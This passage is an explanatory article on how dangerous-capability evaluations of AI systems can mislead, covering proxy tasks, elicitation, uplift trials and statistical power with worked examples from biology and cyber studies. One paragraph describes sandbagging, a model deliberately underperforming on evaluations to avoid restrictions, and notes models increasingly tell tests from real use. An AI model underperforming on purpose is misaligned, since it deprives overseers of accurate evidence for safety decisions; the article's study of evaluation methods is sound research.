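# How Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI Systems Can Mislead

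## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon, breaking into a power company's network or automating AI research. AI developers run such tests before releasing a model, and government bodies and independent research groups run others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines these evaluations as tests of whether a system is approaching or has passed a capability threshold, a level of capability that would make severe harm possible. Developers set these thresholds in advance in their safety frameworks, and a model that reaches one calls for stronger safeguards.

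CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm, so even an impressive skill may not qualify. A model that can explain uranium enrichment hardly helps an ordinary person get a nuclear weapon, because that person still lacks centrifuges and fissile material. A state that already has the equipment might gain more from the model. An evaluation result is therefore meaningful only for a particular actor and a particular harm.

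### From a worry to a decision

Evaluators cannot let the harm happen in a test, so they reason from test results to the harm in steps. As a harmless example, suppose the owner of an escape room, where teams have an hour to solve puzzles and get out of a locked room, wants to know whether an AI system on a phone would let beginners beat her hardest room. If it would, she will collect phones at the door.

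She starts with a threat model, a statement of who might do what and by what means. In hers, first-time players in the hardest room photograph the puzzles and ask the system for answers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses the same parts in an argument about cyberattacks, where a person without technical training finds and exploits software flaws to attack critical national infrastructure. The paper advises developers to test at least the easiest harmful scenarios, because a system that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

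The owner cannot use the hardest room for testing, since every test team would learn its secrets, so she builds a practice room with similar puzzles. The practice room is a proxy task, a safe and measurable stand-in for the activity of concern. Evaluators of AI systems need proxies for more serious reasons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that nobody can test whether an amateur with an AI system could build a bioweapon, but evaluators can test whether the system helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. Passing that exam is very different from building a weapon. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that a proxy should first predict performance on other, similar tasks, with an R² above 0.25, before anyone extends its results to the dangerous one. R² is the share of the variation in one set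 of results that another set accounts for, so a proxy could meet this standard and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. The owner tries different prompts and sharper photographs. Evaluators of AI systems also add scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and manages its work over many steps) and fine-tuning (extra training on the kind of task in question). The elicitation guidelines from the research organisation METR distinguish spurious failures from real ones. Spurious failures, such as a refusal on ethical grounds or a bug that cuts off the instructions, could be removed with a little extra work. Real failures include faulty reasoning about a hard technical point. METR advises evaluators to fix spurious failures even during the final test, but to leave real ones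 uncorrected once they have tried to fix them on separate practice tasks. METR describes this advice as informed guesswork, which it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

Suppose that half of the beginner teams with the system get out of the practice room in time. Interpreting this score requires a comparison. Among beginners without the system, the control arm, one team in five gets out. Among veteran players, the human baseline, three in five do. Vaccaro and colleagues compare the score with the control arm using a ratio, U = performance with AI ÷ performance without it, which here is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. Because the ratio has no units, it can be compared across tasks, but it doesn't show the starting success rate. A rise from 2% to 10% and a rise from 18% to 90% both give U = 5, although the first adds 8 successful people in every hundred and the second adds 72. If nobody succeeds without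 the system, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as needing the closest scrutiny.

Before the trial, the owner had decided to collect phones if beginners with the system escaped as often as veterans. They did not, so players keep their phones. Real evaluations often don't define in advance which results would count as above each threshold, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes doing so as a goal that is still some way off. Without that definition, people can decide what a score means after they have seen it.

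### Question sets, agent tasks and uplift trials

Evaluators measure performance on a proxy task in three main ways. The cheapest is a set of multiple-choice or open-ended questions, and a second AI model can grade the answers against an expert's marking scheme. For the escape room, this would be a quiz on ciphers and combination locks. Question sets cover many topics quickly, but they do not resemble real use, and the AI Security Institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

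In an agent task, the model uses tools to work through many steps on its own. Cybersecurity evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer. A program can score the outcome by checking whether the model found the string.

METR reports results on agent tasks as a time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To calculate it, METR pays experts to attempt the tasks and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a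 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run, and models usually finish much faster than the experts. The tasks are mainly software, machine-learning and security tasks with clear success criteria. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, which is less than someone who knows the project could do.

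In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment arm, which has the AI system, or a control arm, which does not, and give both the same task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that the control arm usually keeps basic internet access, so that the trial measures what the system adds to ordinary search. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition in which the AI system works alone. Without this condition, a participant who only copies the system's answer looks the same as one who has used the system well. The meaning of "uplift" is still unsettled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, has applied it to gains between model versions, with no human comparison.

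Uplift trials come closest to measuring what matters, but they are slow. The AI Security Institute therefore works in tiers. It runs automated tests within days, then does manual work, and moves on to expert probing or uplift trials over several weeks only if the earlier results cause concern. A falsely low score on an early test can therefore mean that nobody runs the later ones. The institute lists as an open question how far the lower tiers can substitute for the higher ones.

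### Where errors enter

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes four kinds of validity from a standard framework for experiments. Construct validity is how well a test measures the capability in question rather than something easier to score. Internal validity is the degree to which the AI system, rather than some other difference between the groups, caused the result. External validity is how well the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. Statistical validity is how well the data support the claimed size and certainty of the effect.

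Even a flawless experiment cannot make up for a badly chosen task. It gives, in the guidelines' phrase, "a credible answer to the wrong question". CSIS reports two biology results that show this risk. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial in a real laboratory, with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether participants completed the work. Anyone who took the written protocol as a measure of laboratory success would have drawn too strong a conclusion from the first study.

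Errors enter the chain at different links, and they do not all push the result the same way.

| Failure | Where it enters | Usual effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Too few participants or test runs | Score, comparison | Chance error in either direction; real effects often go undetected |
| Unequal expertise among participants, baseline groups or graders | Score, comparison | Either direction, depending on who has the greater skill |
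| Control-arm participants use AI | Comparison | Understates uplift |
| The model has seen the answers or can find them | Score | Overstates capability |
| The test is too easy or too hard | Score | Hides differences; often understates capability or uplift |
| People give the system help that nobody records | Elicitation, score | Overstates what the system can do alone |
| A developer judges its own results | Proxy task, threshold, decision | Tends towards "below the threshold" |
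| An outside evaluator depends on the developer | Any link | Tends to favour the developer |

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A rule-in claim is that a system has reached a capability, and a rule-out claim is that it lacks the capability or remains below a threshold. If one beginner team gets out of an escape room because the system solved the puzzles, that is strong evidence for a rule-in claim. Failed attempts cannot fully establish a rule-out claim, because a better prompt or a little practice might have changed the outcome.

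Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can show that a system has at least a certain level of capability, but not that it has no more. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of testing, likewise treats test results as estimates of a lower bound. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on a set of memory-related software flaws. It exploited 5% of them in the original benchmark. With new scaffolding from another team, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

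A demonstrated success is not conclusive, although Barnett and Thiergart call it so, because the model may have memorised the answer or a person may have supplied the decisive step. Evaluators can check a success for either problem, but they have no record to check for prompts that nobody tried. A rule-out claim also needs every link of the chain to hold. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers assign a probability to each claim in the argument and carry these probabilities through to the conclusion. If each of the six links from threat model to threshold had an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all six were sound would be about 74%.

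Some rule-out claims are still useful. *Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how developers might justify the safety of advanced systems, cites GPT-2, a weak early language model, as a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It argues that claims of inability need a large margin between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart concede that for misuse by people, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, though they doubt that current evaluations achieve this. Rule-out claims get harder to defend as models approach the danger threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, though they had not shown that the models would do so.

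A low score may also fail to establish a limit on risk because of weak elicitation, as with GPT-4 Turbo, or because the model deliberately underperforms. A model might do this, which is often called sandbagging, if a good result would lead to restrictions, for instance. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which does not prove sandbagging but removes one reason for dismissing it. Fine-tuning on examples of good performance can reveal some of the ability hidden by either problem, but only if evaluators have such examples. The errors in the table can distort a result even when evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do.

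Both kinds of wrong result do harm. A false alarm leads a developer to delay or restrict a useful model for no benefit, and people may take the next warning less seriously. After a missed danger, the developer releases a model without the safeguards it needed, and if its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, nobody can recall it. Much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer, but a missed danger mostly harms the public.

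Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should guard mainly against missed dangers. They would accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real effect, and recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter standard of 0.5% for new claims, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. With the same number of participants, a trial using the stricter standard will miss more real dangers. That tradeoff is reasonable in ordinary research, but not when the harm could be catastrophic. Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect larger than a limit fixed beforehand. Small trials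 will often fail this test.

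## Too few participants or too few test runs

In the escape-room comparison, half of the beginner teams with the AI system got out, against one in five of those without it. Whether luck could explain that gap depends on how many teams took part, which these rates don't show. Suppose there were ten teams in each group, so five escaped with the system and two without it. If the system were useless and seven of the twenty teams were going to escape anyway, random assignment would put five or more of those seven in the system's group about 17% of the time. With 100 teams in each group, luck would almost never produce a gap of 50 escapes against 20.

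### Significance, power and confidence intervals

The 17% is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the system if the system makes no difference. Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a limit they set beforehand, usually 5%. A one-sided test allots the whole 5% to results in the system's favour. A two-sided test allots half to results in the other direction, so a benefit has to be larger to count as significant.

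This limit controls false alarms but not missed effects. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If the true escape rates were 50% with the system and 20% without it, a two-sided test on ten teams of each kind would have a power of about 32%. About two in three such studies would find "no significant difference", even though the system more than doubles the escape rate.

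A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict because it shows roughly which effects are compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the twenty teams, the observed gap is 30 percentage points and the interval runs from about −10 to +70, so the system might slightly hinder the teams or help almost all of them get out.

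To choose the number of participants in advance, researchers can use a standard approximation for comparing two success rates:

n per arm = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The accepted rate of false alarms determines z₁ (at 5%, 1.96 for a two-sided test and 1.645 for a one-sided test), and the power determines z₂ (0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90%). The escape room would need 36 teams per arm for 80% power. Because the gap between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of participants needed.

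Rare outcomes require the largest samples. The table applies the formula to an AI system that exactly doubles the success rate, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The approximation is rough in the top row, where there are very few successes.

| Success rate without AI | With AI | Participants per arm for 80% power | Power with 76 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,139 | 11% |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 318 | 28% |
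| 10% | 20% | 197 | 41% |
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 79% |

Most uplift trials are small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies, which ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial of 110 people in two equal arms would detect a doubling of the success rate from 10% to 20% only about a third of the time.

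### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the 153-participant trial that CSIS contrasted with a study of written protocols, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They describe it as the largest and longest randomised trial of AI help for novices in a physical biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on harmless tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

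Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive through three rounds of transfer, assembling two specified rings of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants received objectives but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

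Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues planned their study to have 90% power with a one-sided test at 5%. From pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and calculated that they needed about 75 people per arm (the formula above gives 73). In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%, which would still have given the trial about 76% power. But the DNA assembly and virus production proved much harder than the pilots had suggested, and so few people in either arm succeeded (a floor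 effect) that there was little to compare.

With the observed baseline of 6.6%, the power to detect a doubling falls to the 28% in the table. For 80% power, the trial would have needed about 320 people per arm, or about 250 with a one-sided test. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which works from the possible ways of dividing the successes between the arms, as in the calculation for the twenty escape-room teams. The power of that test, calculated over every possible outcome, is 29%. After the trial, they calculated a power of 36% for an odds ratio of 2, where odds are successes divided by failures. That odds ratio raises 6.6% to only 12.4%, slightly less than a doubling, so their method gives a little more power for a given effect.

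Low power also distorts the effects that a study does detect. Suppose AI had really doubled the completion rate and five people in the internet arm had finished. For a significant result on Fisher's test, at least 13 of the 77 people with AI (16.9%) would have had to succeed, which is about 2.6 times the internet arm's rate. Ten successes, which would have reflected the true doubling, would not have been significant. Under the two-sided approximation, the significant results of such trials would show an average gain of about 12 percentage points when the real gain was 6.6. If researchers publish mainly their significant findings, the literature on small trials will include too few effects and overstate their size.

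How much should the null result lower someone's belief in a doubling? Take a reader who thinks it equally likely that AI doubles completion from 6.6% and that it does nothing. If AI doubles the rate, the trial had a 71% chance of finding nothing significant. If AI does nothing, that chance was about 98%, because Fisher's test is cautious when successes are few and its real rate of false alarms here is about 2%. Bayes' rule weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the result:

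0.5 × 0.71 ÷ (0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.42

Learning only that the result was "not significant" should lower this reader's probability that AI doubles the success rate from 50% to 42%. The actual counts are more informative. Four successes against five are about 2.6 times as likely if AI does nothing as if it doubles the rate, when each hypothesis is given the baseline rate that fits the counts best. Knowing the counts should therefore lower the reader's probability from 50% to about 28%, a substantial drop that still falls far short of ruling out a doubling.

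Hong and colleagues got more from their data by looking beyond the core sequence. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner overall. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

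The combined analysis is better evidence than the headline comparison, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it after seeing how few people had finished, not in advance. Their abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. That is a fair description of what happened in that laboratory, but it is too strong as a limit on how much such models can help novices, because the interval extends to an increase of 162%. The interval does make a tenfold increase on a typical task very unlikely, at least for people like these using models of that date.

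### OpenAI's trial and the word "mild"

An earlier dispute was about how to read a null result. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) described a trial with GPT-4, which was then the company's strongest model and is now several generations old. The trial recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers out of 10.

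With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

Part of the reason was a correction for multiple comparisons. Ten independent tests of useless treatments at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. OpenAI compared the arms on every measure, for every task and in both groups. The significance threshold would be 0.5% after correcting for the ten accuracy comparisons alone, and 0.1% after correcting for all fifty comparisons. According to a footnote in the report, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone, without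 the correction.

The correction made real differences harder to detect in a trial this small. With 25 people per arm and a one-sided test at 5%, the true gap must be about 0.7 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread) for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At a limit of 0.5%, the gap must be almost a full standard deviation. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, it worried more about missed dangers than about false alarms.

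Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the Bonferroni correction was a mistake. He wrote that it suits a search through many unrelated possibilities, but OpenAI had one obvious question from the outset, whether people with the model are more accurate. He added that a non-significant result cannot prove the absence of an effect. He was right on both points. "At most" is a claim about the largest plausible effect, and only the upper end of a confidence interval can support it. For example, if the standard deviation of experts' average scores had been 1.5 points, the interval around the gain of 0.88 would have reached about 1.7 points.

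Marcus's case that the results were alarming is weaker. He noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 on the formulation task, against one of the 25 without it, and concluded that the model made experts four times as likely to succeed. Fisher's test gives that comparison a p-value of 0.17, and Marcus picked it out of ten. Small studies tend to exaggerate effects under these conditions. He also noted that experts with the model did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a chance of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the group with the model happened to include a few more of the skilled experts, which is common in small groups, all five results would lean the same way.

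Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded more cautiously that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants, and that neither this trial nor a similar one by RAND was conclusive. He also criticised the scoring. Someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones, so a nearly complete answer could score about as low as one that showed no knowledge. This scoring gives less information per participant, which is a serious problem in a trial with only 25 people in each arm.

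OpenAI kept the number of participants down partly because each repetition of the trial teaches another group of people about biological threats. In medical research, adding participants usually takes only more money and time, but here each new recruit slightly increases the risk that the study is meant to measure.

### Ten attempts by a model

Small samples are also a problem in tests without human participants, where the sample is the number of runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later AISI post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that a newer checkpoint,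 or version, of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

The older checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10, but twenty runs are too few to establish that the newer one is more capable. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the two were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. Evaluators would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. The newer checkpoint may well be better, and AISI has other evidence that it is.

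Small differences in such scores still attract attention. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI's later post reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 as well. With ten runs, one more success adds ten percentage points, so ranking the two models by that difference would mean very little.

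For a rule-in claim the uncertainty matters less, since the interval bears only on how reliably the model can carry out the attack. Zero successes are harder to interpret. If the true success rate is p, the chance of failing n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the failures leave plausible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n when n is large

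Five failures in five runs rule out only success rates above 45%. Ten failures in ten runs rule out rates above 26%, fifty in fifty rule out rates above 6%, and about 300 are needed to rule out rates above 1%. The same formula applies to surveys. If nobody in a survey of 16 people (the size of one Anthropic staff survey) gives a certain answer, as many as 17% of the wider group might still give it.

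The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI had also given the first version ten attempts, ten failures would have been compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, so chance could account for much of the difference. AISI did not infer that the first version was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range.

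An attacker may need only a low success rate. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs will fail all ten runs of an evaluation about 60% of the time, but someone who makes 100 attempts with the same model has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are harder on real networks because failures may alert the defenders, and AISI notes that its ranges carry no penalty for setting off alarms. Where attempts are easy to repeat and hard to notice, though, evaluators need either many more runs than the attacker is likely to make or a measure of partial progress.

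Cost limits the number of runs in the settings where more runs would be most useful. AISI tested several models on "The Last Ones" 10 or 15 times with a budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), but only 5 times with a budget of 100 million. Models progress further with larger budgets, so a rare success is most likely at 100 million tokens, where the small number of runs gives the weakest bound on the success rate.

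More runs cannot make up for too few tasks, either. When evaluators average a model's score over T tasks with R runs each, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error, or typical chance error) is roughly:

variance between tasks ÷ T + variance between runs ÷ (T × R)

Increasing R shrinks only the second part. Suppose a model always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never on another third, and half the time on the rest, in line with METR's description of GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon. Ten runs on each of 6 tasks give a typical error of about 17 percentage points. One run on each of 60 tasks uses the same number of runs but gives a typical error of about 6.5 points. AISI estimates its long time horizons from only six tasks of eight hours or more, and says that a larger set might turn out harder or easier. To reflect this, it calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling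 both the tasks and the runs, which is better than treating every run as independent evidence.

### More information from the same people

Stating a study's statistical power in advance takes little effort, and it stops anyone from presenting a study as reassuring when it had little chance of finding an effect. But the stated power is only as accurate as the guess about the baseline, as Hong and colleagues discovered. A careful plan would give the power for several baselines, including a pessimistic one, along with what the researchers will conclude if the pessimistic one proves right. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, or longer trials that give more people time to finish. Enlarging their trial to 320 people per arm instead would have taken about 100,000 hours of participants' laboratory time, compared with about 24,000 for the trial as planned.

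Recording subtask outcomes yields more information from each participant. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far everyone got. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps, and the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress further. The 21 results are not independent, since nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones, but they show help that a count of finished sequences would miss. The same approach works for testing models. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and the next best model completed 16. This comparison would have been possible even if neither model had ever finished.

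Giving each participant several tasks also helps, though less than the number of tasks suggests, because a person who does well on one tends to do well on the others. If the correlation between any two tasks is r, the average score on m tasks has (1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ m times the variance of the score on a single task. Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.4 between two of their tasks. At that level, giving each person five tasks is about as precise as giving 1.9 times as many people one task each, so 76 people would provide the same precision as roughly 146.

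Both methods change what the trial measures. A person must complete every step to produce a virus, but an improvement in average task scores could come entirely from a step that was never an obstacle. Evaluators can reduce this risk by naming beforehand the steps they believe are the obstacles and reporting the results for those steps separately.

Pooling the results of several trials is another way to reach enough participants. Four trials with 80 people per arm would together provide the 320 per arm that Hong and colleagues lacked. The trials would have to use similar tasks, participants and models, but the available models keep changing. Two new ones came out during the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues gave them to the AI group. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed shared libraries of standard tasks, which would make results easier to combine. But three of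 the 16 studies they discussed were never expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons, so a pooled estimate from the public studies alone could be precise but wrong.

A different decision rule would change the incentives as well as the statistics. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting estimates with intervals rather than a verdict of significant or not. A developer could go further and apply the logic of the equivalence test that Vaccaro and colleagues favour, claiming to be below the threshold only if the upper end of the interval is below a limit fixed in advance. The laboratory trial, whose upper bound was 2.62 times the baseline, would fail with a limit of twice the baseline and pass with a limit of three times.

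A developer that treats "not significant" as safe benefits from recruiting few people, because a small trial rarely finds a significant effect. Under the upper-bound rule, the wide interval from a small trial means the developer has to add safeguards, so a developer confident in its model has a reason to pay for a larger study. The rule also causes more false alarms. Even if AI had no effect on a task with a 6.6% baseline, a trial would need about 460 people per arm to have an 80% chance of excluding a doubling with a 95% interval, so many harmless models would fail a trial of ordinary size. For severe and irreversible harms, the extra false alarms seem acceptable, provided the developer can still run a bigger trial and overturn the result.

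### What a very small study can do

Some researchers reject the goal of statistical power altogether. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model completed all three days of work, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.26 for this difference. With one success in the internet group, the difference would have been significant only if all five people in the AI group had succeeded.

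Romero-Severson and colleagues do not regard this as a failure. They argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense in such studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and laboratory skill is too hard to measure. They think researchers should instead watch closely and collect many kinds of data on how an AI system helps or misleads its user. In their preliminary work, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. They also recommend dividing a protocol into independent segments, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next and observers learn where people get stuck.

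Ten people are enough to find a problem like the red button, which an observer can notice but a table of success rates would conceal. Small studies can also show the designers of a large trial which steps to measure and how hard to make them, which is what the pilots for the 153-person trial got wrong. However, the argument from variability supports larger samples when the aim is to estimate an effect, because the more people differ, the more of them it takes to average out the differences. A developer who wants to claim that a model gives novices little help needs an upper bound on that help, and a study of ten people can't provide a useful one.

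## Unequal expertise among participants, human baselines and graders

In a small trial, an uneven split of skilled participants between the arms can look like an effect of AI. Suppose the escape-room owner tests individual players instead of teams. She recruits ten veterans, who escape 60% of the time, and ten beginners, who escape 20% of the time, and splits the twenty at random into two groups of ten. The chance that a given group gets k of the veterans is

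C(10, k)² ÷ C(20, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding up the lopsided cases shows that one of the groups will get seven or more veterans about 18% of the time. With seven veterans and three beginners, a group should average 48%, and the other group 32%. If the group with more veterans also has the AI system, a useless system will seem to raise the escape rate by half. If the veterans are mostly in the control arm, a system that really adds 16 percentage points to everyone's chances will seem useless, because both groups will average 48%.

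Random assignment favours neither arm in the long run, and a correct confidence interval already allows for unlucky splits. But the difference between two small groups can mislead when readers take it at face value. In a larger trial, with 100 veterans and 100 beginners, a split of 55 to 45 or worse is about as common as a split of 7 to 3 or worse among twenty people, but a 55-to-45 split produces a gap of only 4 points.

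### Balancing the arms

The owner can prevent the problem with stratified randomisation, which means sorting players into veterans and beginners first, then randomly assigning half of each group to each arm. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial had the same protection because it compared biologists only with biologists and students only with students. Stratifying takes almost no extra work, but the benefit is modest. In the owner's trial it improves precision about as much as recruiting a fifth more players, because most of the chance error comes from individual players' luck, not from the mix of veterans and beginners. She also has to compare veterans with veterans and beginners with beginners in the analysis, or her interval will stay as wide as before.

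Job titles and years of experience are rough measures of skill, so researchers can give everyone a short pre-test before assigning them to arms. They can stratify on the scores or use covariate adjustment later to estimate the effect of AI among people with similar starting skill. If the pre-test correlates at r with the final result, adjustment removes roughly r² of the chance variation. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of it, which improves precision about as much as adding a third more participants. A correlation of 0.7 improves precision about as much as almost doubling the number of participants.

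Adjustment can also correct for an unlucky split. Among the owner's players, veterans average 60% in both arms and beginners average 20% in both, so the false 16-point gap disappears when she compares each kind of player separately. But she should choose the adjustments before seeing any results, or she could try several and keep the one she likes. She should also adjust only for skills she measured before the trial. If the AI system teaches people about ciphers, adjusting for how well they understand ciphers at the end would remove part of the effect she wants to measure.

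### Skill with AI

Subject expertise helps people in both arms, whereas skill with AI mostly helps those who have the system. Participants' skill with AI can therefore change the result even when the arms are perfectly balanced. Suppose a system raises the success rate from 20% to 50% for practised users, but only from 20% to 25% for people new to AI. If one participant in five is practised, the average gain is 10 percentage points. If four in five are practised, the average gain is 25 points.

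Subject expertise and skill at using AI need to be measured separately because people often have one without the other. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the biosecurity research group SecureBio describes a test it built and reports that all the virologists it asked said they did not use language models in their work. A trial that recruited such virologists as its experts would be testing people who are new to using AI.

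If one arm of a trial has more practised AI users than the other, AI skill becomes a confounder, and researchers could mistake its effect for the system's. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest screening recruits for proficiency, stratifying on previous use, giving introductory training and adjusting for skill afterwards. Screening and training also change what the trial measures. A trial that admits only practised users estimates what the system does for them, which may be far more than it does for the average person. If only the treatment arm gets training, the trial measures the combined effect of the system and the training, so the control arm should get an equally good lesson in searching the internet.

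### RAND's attack-planning teams

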